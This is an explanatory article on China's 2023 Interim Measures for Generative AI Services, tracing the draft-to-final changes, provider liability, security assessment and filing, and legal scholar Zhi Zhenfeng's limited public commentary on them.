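# Zhi Zhenfeng's commentary on China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

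## Who is Zhi Zhenfeng, and which rules was Zhi explaining?

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are the first Chinese rules specifically for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and online content, published a draft in April 2023. A less strict final version took effect on 15 August. It makes companies responsible for what their models generate and requires services that can sway public opinion to pass a safety review. Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋) is a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution in Beijing. The Chinese press has interviewed Zhi about AI legislation.

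### Zhi's post and public record

The clearest statement of Zhi's professional position is in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), where the editor introduces Zhi as a research fellow at the CASS Institute of Law. "Research fellow" usually translates 研究员, the academies' equivalent of a full professor. The article is an English version of an interview that the newspaper Legal Daily conducted in July 2026 with Zhi and Dai Xin, deputy dean of the law school at Peking University, about China's plan to speed up AI legislation. Because the interview concerns future laws and took place three years after the Interim Measures, it is poor evidence of what Zhi thought of the rules in 2023.

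An older report by Zhi, *打造“高起点、高品位、高品格、高品质”的法学研究学术平台*, covers a symposium about law journals at the Institute of Law on 11 December 2013. Global Law Review, which began in 1979 as a collection of translated legal scholarship, hosted the symposium. The report indicates that Zhi was connected with the Institute almost ten years before the CAC wrote its draft.

There is so far no known statement by Zhi from April to December 2023 on the draft or the final text, and no record of Zhi advising on the rules or helping to draft them. It would be a mistake to fill this gap in the list of dated statements with the opinions of Zhi's colleagues.

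In August 2023, the month the Interim Measures took effect, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) issued a complete model statute on AI. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, published an English version as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). DigiChina's editor calls the text an unofficial scholars' draft. It is good evidence that people at CASS wanted to influence legislation. Zhi also works at CASS, but that alone does not make Zhi a co-author or commit Zhi to the group's views.

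### What an expert interpretation is

Around the time they publish a new rule, Chinese regulators often release short commentaries on it by legal scholars, officials or research institute staff, under the heading 专家解读 ("expert interpretation"). A typical commentary explains why the rule was needed, goes through its main provisions and praises them. The readers are the companies that must comply with the rule, the local officials who will enforce it, and the general public.

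A commentary like this is evidence only that the regulator was content to have the rule presented this way. It is not binding, and officials who apply the rule and judges who hear disputes about it work from the text. It is also not independent review, since a regulator has little reason to publish a scholar who thinks the rule is bad. General praise is therefore not very informative. A commentary is more useful when the commentator takes a position on an ambiguous term or offers a reason that the regulator has not offered.

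The regulator also gave three reasons for acting in its official questions and answers on the final text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. The first was the duty to carry out instructions from Xi Jinping and the Party leadership. Here the regulator quoted a Politburo meeting that had called for attention to general-purpose AI, an environment for innovation and precautions against risk. The second was the problems the technology had brought, including false information, misuse of personal data and discrimination. The third was the need to implement existing statutes. A scholar may repeat these reasons, but they are not evidence of what any particular scholar thinks.

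Press coverage in July 2023 was similar in tone to the expert interpretation. People's Daily's *China issues new rules on generative AI* (2023) relied on Xin Yongfei, director of the policy and economics institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Xin argued that AI systems cannot explain their decisions to the public and may behave in ways that are hard to supervise. The article presents the duties of assessment, registration and disclosure as the answer. Xin's academy works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the departments that issued the rules.

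For China Daily, Cao (2023) quoted two people further from government in *Measures issued for managing generative AI services*. Zhao Zhanling, a Beijing lawyer, was "glad" to see the rules, and Zheng Ning, a law scholar at the Communication University of China, found more support for research in them than in the draft. Neither offered any criticism. With approval this uniform, a favourable comment from Zhi would be expected, so Zhi's reasons would be of more interest than the approval itself.

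### How the rules came about

China had two sets of rules for algorithms before it had any specifically for generative AI. The CAC and other departments issued the first at the end of 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. It covers recommendation algorithms, which choose and rank what people see in a news feed, an online shop or a video app. Its legal definition of "recommendation" is wider than the everyday meaning and includes algorithms that generate or synthesise content.

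The second set of rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and covers deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for using deep learning and similar techniques to produce or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The best-known concern was deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of real people, but the definition also covers software that writes text or holds a conversation.

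By then the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT (in November 2022). A similar Chinese chatbot would already have fallen under the deep synthesis rules. The CAC was therefore adding a third layer of rules when it turned to generative AI. Companies were already registering algorithms under the earlier rules, which helps explain the later duties.

The CAC published its draft, the Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, on 11 April 2023. It had 21 articles and was open for public comment until 10 May, as Cao (2023) reported on the day of its release in *China invites public opinion on generative AI draft regulation*. Its stated purpose was to stimulate the "healthy development and standardized application" of generative AI, in the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The CAC's leading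 justification for the final text relies on a statement from a Politburo meeting held on 28 April, during the comment period and after the CAC had written the draft.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed, according to the order that opens its *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Six other departments agreed to the measures, and the order is dated 10 July. It gives no date for their agreement, so an outsider cannot tell whether the wording changed after the May meeting.

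The CAC and its partners published the final Measures on 13 July. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, by the lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lists those partners: the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body; the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security; and the National Radio and Television Administration. The three lawyers describe the text as substantially revised in response to public feedback. It had 24 articles and took effect on 15 August, which gave companies about a month to prepare.

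Anyone who commented on the measures in May or June 2023 was discussing the draft, unless they had seen the unpublished final text. Praise or criticism of one version may not apply to the other.

The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which in Chinese law rank below statutes passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee and below administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. Article 1 lists four statutes as the basis for the measures: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. *A Quick Glance at China's First Regulatory Endeavour on Generative AI*, a lawyers' note from Chambers, describes the measures as transitional by design and says the State Council's legislative plan for 2023 included a draft AI law.

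### What the rules cover, and the terms they use

The Interim Measures apply to services that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. They define generative AI as models and related technology that can produce such content. The rules do not cover a university that builds a model for its own research, or a company that uses one only internally, as long as it does not offer the service to the mainland public. The Measures do not define "the public", so there is some doubt about whether they cover services sold only to other businesses. News publishing, film production and artistic creation may have further rules.

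*China*, a note for the Law Library of Congress (Zhang, 2023), points to a new article on services from outside mainland China. If one of these services breaks Chinese law, the CAC is to notify the relevant bodies, which then take technical or other measures against it.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, an organisation or person that offers a generative AI service. This includes offering it through a programming interface, which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model, so a firm can be a provider even if its name is not on the chatbot. A user is an organisation or person that generates content with the service.

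The rules give providers content producer responsibility, the legal responsibility of someone who makes online content rather than someone who only hosts or passes on what others have made. If a person asks a chatbot for an essay and the essay contains something illegal, the rules treat the company behind the chatbot as the essay's producer, even though the company chose neither the topic nor the words of the request.

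Two further duties apply only to services with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilisation", meaning services that can shape what people think about public matters or move them to act together. Chinese regulators were using this test well before ChatGPT. A provider whose service meets it must carry out a security assessment, which is a safety review under existing state rules, and register the service's algorithm with the CAC. The registration duty, known as algorithm filing, comes from the rules on recommendation algorithms. According to Chambers, it was not yet clear who owed the two duties when a model developer and a specialist company built a service together.

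The last terms come from policy more than from law. Article 3 commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security, and the CAC describes its approach as inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管). Chinese officials use this phrase for new technologies in general, meaning that the state gives a new industry room to grow while watching for serious harm. A related term is classified and graded supervision, under which the strictness of oversight is supposed to vary with the type of service and its risk. The Interim Measures do not set out the classes or grades, so in August 2023 a provider could not work out how strict its own supervision would be.

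## Who answers for what a model generates, and how did Zhi justify it?

Both the April and July 2023 versions of the rules hold the provider responsible for what its model generates, but the CAC relaxed some of the related duties in the July version. Providers no longer had to guarantee that output was true or retrain a faulty model within three months. Zhi has made no known statement about these duties or the objections to them, so the arguments below come from other scholars and from lawyers.

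### Four duties in the draft and the final text

The table compares the draft, which Huang and colleagues translated, with the final text from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

| Duty | Draft (April 2023) | Interim Measures (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Content producer responsibility | Article 5: the provider is responsible as the producer of the content its product generates. | Article 9: the provider is responsible, in accordance with law, as a producer of online content. It must also sign a service agreement with registered users. |
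| Banned content | Article 4: content must reflect socialist core values. The ban includes all false information and anything that may disrupt the economic or social order. | Article 4: providers and users must uphold socialist core values. The ban includes "false and harmful" information and harm to the national image. |
| Accuracy and training data | Articles 4 and 7: output must be true and accurate, and the provider must be able to ensure the quality of training data. | Articles 4 and 7: the provider must take effective measures to improve the accuracy of output and the quality of training data. |
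| Response to illegal output | Article 15: the provider must filter the content and, within three months, retrain the model or take similar steps to stop it recurring. | Article 14: the provider must promptly stop and remove the content, correct the problem by retraining or similar steps, and report to the authorities. |

The first duty changed the least. The CAC had already separated content producers from platforms in its 2019 rules on the "online information content ecosystem", and Article 9 uses the same term for a producer. So the final wording puts AI companies in a category that officials already knew how to handle.

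The service agreement is new. PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, found that the final text placed more emphasis on the balance of responsibility between providers and users. An agreement can define their obligations to each other, but nothing in Article 9 allows a provider to transfer its own responsibility to the user.

Socialist core values are an official list of twelve values that the Communist Party promotes, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The list of banned content beneath them covers subversion, separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography in both the draft and the final text. The CAC narrowed the draft's ban on "false information" to "false and harmful" information, which would hardly include a chatbot's mistake about the height of a mountain. The final list ends with a reference to content that laws and administrative regulations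 prohibit, which suggests that the CAC meant to apply existing bans rather than create new ones, but it also includes harm to national security and interests and harm to the national image, which were not on the draft's list.

The Interim Measures ban false content, but *Research on Risk and Governance of the Disinformation by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises them for leaving unclear which authority supervises it, what that authority must do and who is liable.

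The change on accuracy matters most because of how language models work. A model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. The draft required all output to be "true and accurate", so a provider would have violated it with its model's first such error, known as a hallucination, however careful the provider had been. Lawyers call this an obligation of result. The final text instead imposes an obligation of means, so an official has to ask what the provider did to prevent errors and whether those measures were effective. Article 4 also ties the measures to the type of service, so a medical chatbot could reasonably face a higher standard than a tool for writing poems.

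The draft also required providers to be able to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which raised a similar difficulty. Developers train models on enormous collections of text that include novels, advertisements and rumours, and nobody can vouch for every sentence. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024) describes the change from "ensure" in the draft to "improving" in the final Measures as an easing of the provider's obligations. Article 7 still requires that data come from lawful sources and that training not infringe intellectual property rights.

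### Is Article 14 a safe harbour?

The draft's three-month deadline applied to any output that broke the Measures, whether the provider noticed it or a user reported it. Retraining a large model to remove one kind of answer is slow and may not work, and it can change how the model answers other questions. Article 14 drops the deadline and applies only to illegal content that the provider discovers. It requires the provider to take the immediate steps "promptly" but sets no deadline for correcting the model.

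Article 14 is lighter in some respects, but it adds a duty to report. The practical problem is that it does not name the authority that should receive the report. Sheng Xiaobao, Liu Jinming and Yao Qian (2026), researchers at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, found in *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究* that the internet police, the CAC and the industry ministry have unclear and overlapping responsibilities for generated content. They recommend first defining each department's role, then setting up a way for the departments to share information.

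Li Aijun, who heads an institute of internet finance law at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave Article 14 a generous reading within days of its publication. In *财经三人谈* (2023), a set of three short commentaries for the news site Huanqiu, Li compared Article 14 to a "safe harbour", a rule that protects an online company from liability if it meets certain conditions, such as removing illegal material once it knows about it. In Li's view, a provider that stays within the limits acts lawfully.

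The wording of Article 14 gives little support to Li's comparison with a safe harbour. It lists what a provider must do but does not promise that a provider who complies will escape liability. Safe harbours also usually protect companies that carry other people's content, whereas Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of the content. The comparison works better as a prediction that officials will be lenient with companies that fix problems quickly.

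The argument for a safe harbour is stronger in copyright law. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, points out that Chinese rules do not clearly separate providing content from providing a service, which leaves courts unsure which law to apply. Courts have usually dealt with new kinds of online service by extending the rules for companies that store users' files. Xiong would do the same for generative AI, requiring a provider to take "necessary measures" once a rights holder notifies it. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces the infringing material, those measures could include changing the relevant parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output.

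*Deconstructing the Framework and Reconstructing the Regulatory Regime*, an article in a Xihua University journal, is more sceptical and predicts that rules relying on notice and deletion will fail systematically. Unlike a platform, a model has no stored post to delete, and it may produce the same claim in new words for the next user. Xiong's condition of reliable reproduction deals with part of this problem, but it does not help with a falsehood that appears once in every thousand answers.

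### Why the provider, and not the user or the model?

The model itself is the easiest party to rule out, because generative AI has no legal personality in civil law. It cannot be sued and has no money to pay damages. Yang Xianbin (2024) starts from this point in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*. Yang sees the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager, and concludes that the provider has a duty to review content.

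The provider also has the most control. Guo Jianan (2026), in *生成式人工智能的内容安全风险*, traces content risks to the opacity of the technology, the difficulty of controlling generation and the wide range of output. Some of these risks begin in the training data and the algorithm. A user can reword a question, but only someone who controls the model or the service can retrain the model or add a filter that protects other users.

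Some scholars nevertheless put more weight on users. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) argue in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* that once a model is in use, whether a risk becomes a harm depends mainly on the user's instructions, settings and choice of situation. They would normally require users to label generated content and check the results. Professional users whose work carries high risks would also have to manage those risks, control the quality of the data they enter and maintain the system. Zhang and Zhang, in *Logic and Pathways of Content Governance of Generative AI*, propose soft rules in advance for developers and hard rules after the fact for users.

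These proposals make sense for deliberate misuse, such as ordering a fake news report from a chatbot. The Interim Measures already do some of what they propose, since Article 4 binds users as well as providers, and Article 14 requires providers to act against users who break the law, for example by restricting or ending their access. The proposals make less sense when a user asks an honest question and gets an answer they have no way of recognising as false.

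### An example: a chatbot invents a crime

Suppose a user is thinking of hiring a local accountant and asks a chatbot about her. The chatbot falsely replies that a court once convicted her of fraud, and the user hires someone else.

Under the draft, the provider is responsible for the answer as its producer, and it breaks the accuracy rule as soon as the untrue answer appears. Once the provider learns that the text damages someone's reputation, Article 13 requires it to stop the generation and prevent further harm. Article 15 also requires it to filter the claim and gives it three months, presumably from the discovery or report, to stop the model from repeating it.

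The Interim Measures also make the provider responsible, and Article 4 forbids violating another person's right to reputation. The inaccuracy alone is no longer a breach if the provider took effective measures against errors. Once the provider discovers the illegal content, it must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter, but the Measures don't set a fixed number of days. Article 15 of the final text does require a complaints channel with published response times, so the accountant can at least hold the provider to its own timetable.

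Neither text determines how much money she gets. The Measures govern the provider's relationship with the state, and a claim for damages would depend on civil law. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, expects such awards to be modest because the provider's fault at the moment of generation is negligence and a private conversation usually reaches few people. Xu would not make the provider pay for the harm that follows when someone else acts on or spreads the falsehood, and would usually exclude damages for emotional distress. On that view, the accountant might recover little for the lost client, although that was her main loss from the false answer.

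Xu's other remedy, which may help her more, is a correction that the provider could send to every user who saw the claim or publish on a dedicated page. A chatbot company with conversation records can often identify those users, whereas a newspaper cannot tell exactly who read a false story. Xu does not think a formal apology, a common remedy in Chinese reputation cases, suits this situation.

Yang's basic rule is supplementary liability, under which the provider pays a share that the main wrongdoer has failed to pay and can then try to recover it. This rule is hard to apply to the accountant's case, because the user did nothing wrong and there is no obvious main wrongdoer besides the provider. If the provider knew or should have known about the violation, Yang would hold it jointly liable, and it might owe punitive damages. The accountant would therefore be wise to complain in writing, since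 a second false answer after a complaint would be much harder to excuse.

By the time Xu wrote, Chinese courts had decided disputes about AI companions, cloned voices and face-swapping. Scholars have continued to study false statements by chatbots, and the law journal Caijing Faxue (2026) opened its March issue with an article by Cheng Xiao on liability for reputational damage caused by generative AI.

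### Objections to provider responsibility

Nobody can fully predict what a large model will generate. *Legal Risks and Governance Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, lists hallucination and "emergence", where a model shows abilities or behaviour that its developers did not plan, as sources of risk. If a provider cannot foresee an answer, it seems unfair to treat the provider like an author who chose the words.

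The final text meets this objection on accuracy, where reasonable effort can now be enough, but not on banned content. Article 4 still says that services must not generate such content, even if the provider took every available precaution. A provider can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by training a model to refuse certain requests and by checking each answer before the user sees it. The Beijing article suggests borrowing from "constitutional AI", in which developers give a model written principles and train it to criticise and revise its own answers. It would combine this with continuous feedback on output. This is more realistic than demanding perfection, but the Measures do not say that a provider who did it would be safe.

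Another objection is that the Interim Measures do not fit the way companies now build AI services. One company may develop a general model, a second may adapt it for hospitals, and a third may run the app that patients use. Qin Ruibiao (2024), in *Generative AI Governance in the Era of Large Models*, argues that the Measures rely on ideas from an earlier period, including the idea that a single platform is responsible for what happens on it. Qin would set different rules for different layers of this chain and extend responsibility to more of the companies in it.

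The drafting history supports Qin. Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* noted that the draft made companies responsible for the content whether they supplied the underlying technology or built applications. The final definition of a provider also covers services offered through programming interfaces, so if the chatbot in the example ran on another company's model, both companies could be providers. The Measures give no rule for dividing the responsibility between them. The app company could filter the accountant's name within hours but might be unable to retrain the model, and the developer that could retrain it might never hear of the complaint.

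Three years later, in *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* (2026), a Renmin University working group led by Yang Dong and Li Mingxuan still identified missing rules for new kinds of platform and the allocation of liability for harmful content as two of the main challenges generative AI poses for governing online content.

Responsibility for outcomes may also make providers censor too much. A provider gets in trouble with the regulator if its chatbot produces banned content, but the regulator has no obvious reason to object if the chatbot annoys a user by refusing a lawful question about history or politics. A cautious company will therefore block far more than the law requires, especially where the ban uses broad terms such as "national image". The Xihua article describes the duty of care as caught between "over-defence" and "escape from responsibility". It proposes liability based on fault, with one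 set of duties to prevent harm and another to respond to it.

Fault-based liability would help in disputes such as the accountant's, where a court can consider what the provider knew and did. It would do less about political censorship, because that pressure comes from the regulator rather than from people claiming damages. The July changes did not remove that pressure. They gave providers more leeway than the draft did on ordinary factual errors, but hardly any more to allow uncensored output about the state.

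Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, go further and interpret the rules as a political choice to slow down generative AI in China. Any slowdown did not prevent Chinese models from becoming widely used. In 2025, Liu and Ma named DeepSeek alongside ChatGPT as a typical example of the technology. Wide use does not resolve the concern about censorship, since a popular model can still refuse many lawful questions.

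## Which services must pass a security assessment, and how did Zhi read that duty?

The April draft would have required a security assessment from every generative AI service offered to the public. The Interim Measures require one only from services that meet the public opinion test. In practice the narrower test seems to exempt few general chatbots, and the filing that goes with the assessment works much like a permit to launch.

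Zhi has made no known statement about this duty as it stood in 2023. Zhi came closest in a July 2026 Legal Daily interview, when discussing assessment and filing as general tools of AI law. Zhi wanted China to improve both over the next three to five years and, when the time is right, move them from departmental rules into higher-ranking law to give them more authority and make enforcement more effective. Zhi also counted them among the ways to maintain a safety baseline under existing law while specialised legislation deals with new problems. Zhi did not complain that the duties were too heavy, or discuss whether they amount to a licence or how they fit graded supervision.

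### The path to launch

If a company wants to offer the public a chatbot it has trained, and the chatbot meets the public opinion test, Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires the company to complete a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and file its algorithm.

The main existing provisions on assessment date from 2018, and regulators wrote them for services such as forums and live streaming. They let a company assess itself or hire someone else to do it, and the company then submits a report to the internet regulator and the police. To file an algorithm, a company describes it, explains where it is used and attaches a self-assessment. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms give companies ten working days after a service starts to file, so on paper they can launch first.

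Regulators have since added a procedure that Article 17 does not mention, filing for the generative AI service itself. They do this in the name of the Interim Measures, and the industry usually calls it model filing. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) also describes a lighter route, called registration, for an app or function that directly calls a model someone else has already filed.

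| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | The safety of the service, including its data and output | The company or a hired assessor, which reports to the authorities |
| Algorithm filing | The algorithm and its use | CAC |
| Model filing | The generative AI service | National CAC, through its local office |
| Registration | An app or function that calls a filed model | Local CAC office |

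Once the service is running, the company must display the model's name and its filing or launch number prominently or on the product page.

The Interim Measures do not explain model filing, set a deadline for deciding on a filing, or list grounds for refusal. Many companies are also unsure whether they need to do anything. Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, describe businesses adding models to customer service, marketing, training and office software, and warn that they often give too little weight to whether they can go live straight away.

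### Did the final text narrow the duty?

Article 6 of the draft, which Huang and colleagues translated, applied to any use of generative AI to serve the public. Before launch, the provider had to submit a security assessment to the CAC under the 2018 provisions and file its algorithm. Article 17 of the Interim Measures keeps both duties for a narrower group of services but drops the wording that required the assessment before launch.

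This looks like a concession, and it fits the general direction of the July changes. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes a sharp turn from a draft dominated by control to a final text that took more account of innovation. Cai Peng (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, compared the two versions and found the final duties more restrained.

Some lawyers nevertheless read the change to the assessment duty as a tightening, and the wording gives that reading some support. The draft named one existing set of assessment provisions, so a company could look up what they required. The final measures refer to "relevant state provisions", which can include rules that regulators write later. Model filing appeared afterwards, which makes this reading more convincing than it would have been in July 2023.

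The effect of the concession depends on how officials interpret the test. The 2018 provisions list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video and similar services, then add any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise society. A chatbot that answers each user in private is not much like a forum, but one with millions of users can influence what they think about a war or a government policy, even if they never talk to each other.

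Practice points towards the broad reading. Among the services that completed filing in September and October 2026, the CAC counted three that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human interaction, and none of those descriptions suggests a public forum. A tool that only turns sales figures into charts has a better claim to exemption. The number of such tools can't be worked out from the filing lists, because properly exempt services don't appear on them.

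### Research, internal use and services from abroad

The exemption in Article 2 is clearer. The draft covered "research, development, and utilization" of generative AI products to serve the mainland public, as translated by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023). A developer could reasonably worry that this applied to models still in development. The final text exempts research and internal use.

Duan and colleagues saw two practical benefits in the exemption. Developers have much less compliance work while they are building a model, and companies can use generative AI to make their own staff more efficient with less legal worry. For example, a bank whose employees use a model to summarise internal reports would not need an assessment under Article 17, but it would lose the exemption if it opened the model to its customers. The exemption is less useful to a laboratory that plans to release its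 model, because the Measures' requirements on training data would apply to work it had already done once the model was released.

Foreign companies are not exempt just because they are abroad. Han Kun expected the draft to cover ChatGPT, Google Bard, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Article 20 of the final text relies mainly on cutting off foreign services that break Chinese rules. It does not name the bodies that must act when the CAC notifies them, but network operators and app stores are the obvious candidates.

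Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, report that a leading app store operator announced on 31 July 2023, before the Measures took effect, that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. The operator told developers that they lacked the necessary permits and cited the earlier deep synthesis rules. A Chinese developer who builds an app on an unfiled foreign model still cannot use the lighter registration route today, because it is only for apps that call a model already on file.

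Foreign brands can complete the filing process. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in a November 2026 headline that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had done so for use on tablets and laptops.

### What an assessment checks

When the Interim Measures took effect, providers had no national document on how to assess a generative model. The 2018 provisions covered matters such as user identity checks, logs and complaint channels, which are of little use in judging whether a language model gives dangerous answers. A national standards committee addressed this in February 2024 with a technical document on basic security requirements. According to Jia Kai's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, this was the first time a national body had set substantive requirements for what an assessment of AI algorithms should examine.

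The document names 31 risks, in groups that include violations of socialist core values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. Providers then test samples of their data and their model's answers against these risks.

| Test in the 2024 document | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check training data | 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
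| Software checks training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers risk questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model gets questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Model gets questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A provider must also avoid any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

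A model can pass the assessment with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, but Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans illegal output without any tolerance for error. A provider that passes could therefore still break the law.

The last test in the table addresses the worry that providers will censor too much. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot refuse everything sensitive. The safeguard is modest, though, because the provider writes the question bank and a bland official answer counts as an answer. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the document, notes that the document's guidance on political and historical questions is specific to China's tightly censored internet, while risks such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information are familiar elsewhere. CSET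 also points to a clause, added since an October 2023 draft, on assessing the supply chain for the hardware that models run on.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year. Its chapters cover training data, the model and security measures, and an annex marked as informative gives the assessment methods. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not compulsory. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, the final standard goes into much more detail than an earlier draft about keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless there is explicit permission to use them. CSET doubts that the stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

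Jia similarly says that the effect of the 2024 document depends on how regulators, companies and outside assessors use it. If the officials who issue filing numbers consult a voluntary standard, a company that needs a number has a strong reason to meet that standard.

### Is filing a licence?

Filing (备案) is not formally a licence. It ordinarily means giving information to an authority for its records. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow a department to create a new licence through its own rules, and the Interim Measures do not purport to create one.

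The first launches looked more like the result of an approval process. Baidu, the search company, had offered its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group of users since March 2023. On 31 August, sixteen days after the Measures took effect, it opened the chatbot to everyone, and SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu AI opened theirs the same day. It would be odd for several competitors to launch on the same day if they had only needed to notify the regulator. The law firm Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)* also calls the security assessment a pivotal step for market entry.

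By December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security was describing filing in much the same way as critics of filing did. It called filing an "admission procedure" (准入程序) and not proof of safety, according to Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau meant this as a warning to companies that relax once they have their filing number, but a procedure that controls admission seems to have the same effect as a licence.

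The difference matters to an applicant because a Chinese authority that refuses a licence must give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, and the law sets time limits for deciding. A company stuck in an informal approval process has a much weaker position. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), a study of algorithm filing, proposes bringing the practice closer to the ordinary meaning of "filing". Officials would receive the documents, check that the procedure is in order and tell applicants what they need to correct. After launch, regulators would rely more on random inspections and closer supervision of companies with poor credit records.

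Zhi proposed raising filing and assessment to a higher legal level. This could solve the formal problem, since a statute can create a licence, but it could equally give the present procedure more force without giving applicants any new protection. Zhi asked for authority and effectiveness, which mainly concern the regulator.

The procedures already form a rough scale of graded supervision. Services outside the public opinion test need neither filing nor registration, apps that use a filed model register locally, and services with their own models file with the national regulator. This scale grades companies more by their place in the supply chain than by the harm they could do. A medical app that uses a filed model may be riskier than a new model that writes poems. Grading the models themselves is hard because, as Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial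 Intelligence* points out, large language models are general-purpose, unlike the task-specific systems before them.

### How many services have filed, and who checks them?

The totals have grown quickly. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) carries the CAC's midyear figures.

| Date | Services filed | Apps or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 538 | 263 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
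| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

New filings have been fairly steady, at 120 in May and June 2026 and 133 in September and October. New registrations more than tripled over the same period, from 68 to 224. More companies may be building on existing models, or companies that were already running such apps may have decided they should register.

The system has let through more than 1,200 services, so it is clearly not a ban. But the totals count only successful applicants. Without the number of refusals and withdrawals, or the usual waiting time, they are weak evidence that the process is easy.

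A company still has duties after it registers. The police ministry's bureau says that an app serving the public counts as a separate provider and must complete its own registration and security assessment, even if the underlying model is already on file. This partly answers the question Chambers raised in 2023 about who owes these duties when two companies build a service together. The bureau also warns that a company's written safety rules may count against it in an inspection if it cannot show that it followed them.

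A company may therefore file with the CAC and then face an inspection by the police. Sheng and colleagues also found that regulators' technical tools do not match what they need to supervise. They propose a tiered system for content safety, backed by better technology. Until the departments settle who does what, a company with a filing number from one of them has limited assurance about the others.

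## How did Zhi defend the balance between development and safety?

Zhi's known defence of the balance comes from the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. Zhi treated safety as a minimum that existing law should secure, and innovation as the aim that new law should prioritise. It is not known whether Zhi defended the April 2023 draft, wanted changes or shifted emphasis before August. The rules moved towards development between April and July 2023, though much less on political content than on industry.

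### Zhi's argument

The fullest version is in the Chinese text of the Legal Daily interview. The English excerpts in China Daily run Zhi's and Dai Xin's answers together, so a reader of the English cannot tell whose view is whose. In the Chinese, Zhi said that laws on a frontier technology must respect the unity of development and 安全, a word that covers both safety and security. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning is roughly this:

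1. Development requires data, algorithms and computing power to circulate, and clear rules on what data companies may train on. It also requires research funding, protection of intellectual property, skilled people and room for experiments that fail.
2. Safety requires a minimum that nobody may fall below. Officials can hold it with existing law, including assessment and filing, while the law also guards against misuse of personal information and discrimination by algorithms.
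3. The uses of AI differ so much between industries that one law for all of them risks dissolving into vague principles. Narrower rules can be more precise.
4. Lawmakers can therefore deal with urgent problems first, legislate where they understand the subject well enough, and revise as they learn.
5. So law can serve both aims, and new legislation should concentrate on removing obstacles to AI while existing law maintains the minimum.

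The third premise is plausible, but it supports the Interim Measures less than it seems to. The Measures cover a narrow range of technology but apply across industries, so a homework helper and a medical chatbot fall under the same 24 articles.

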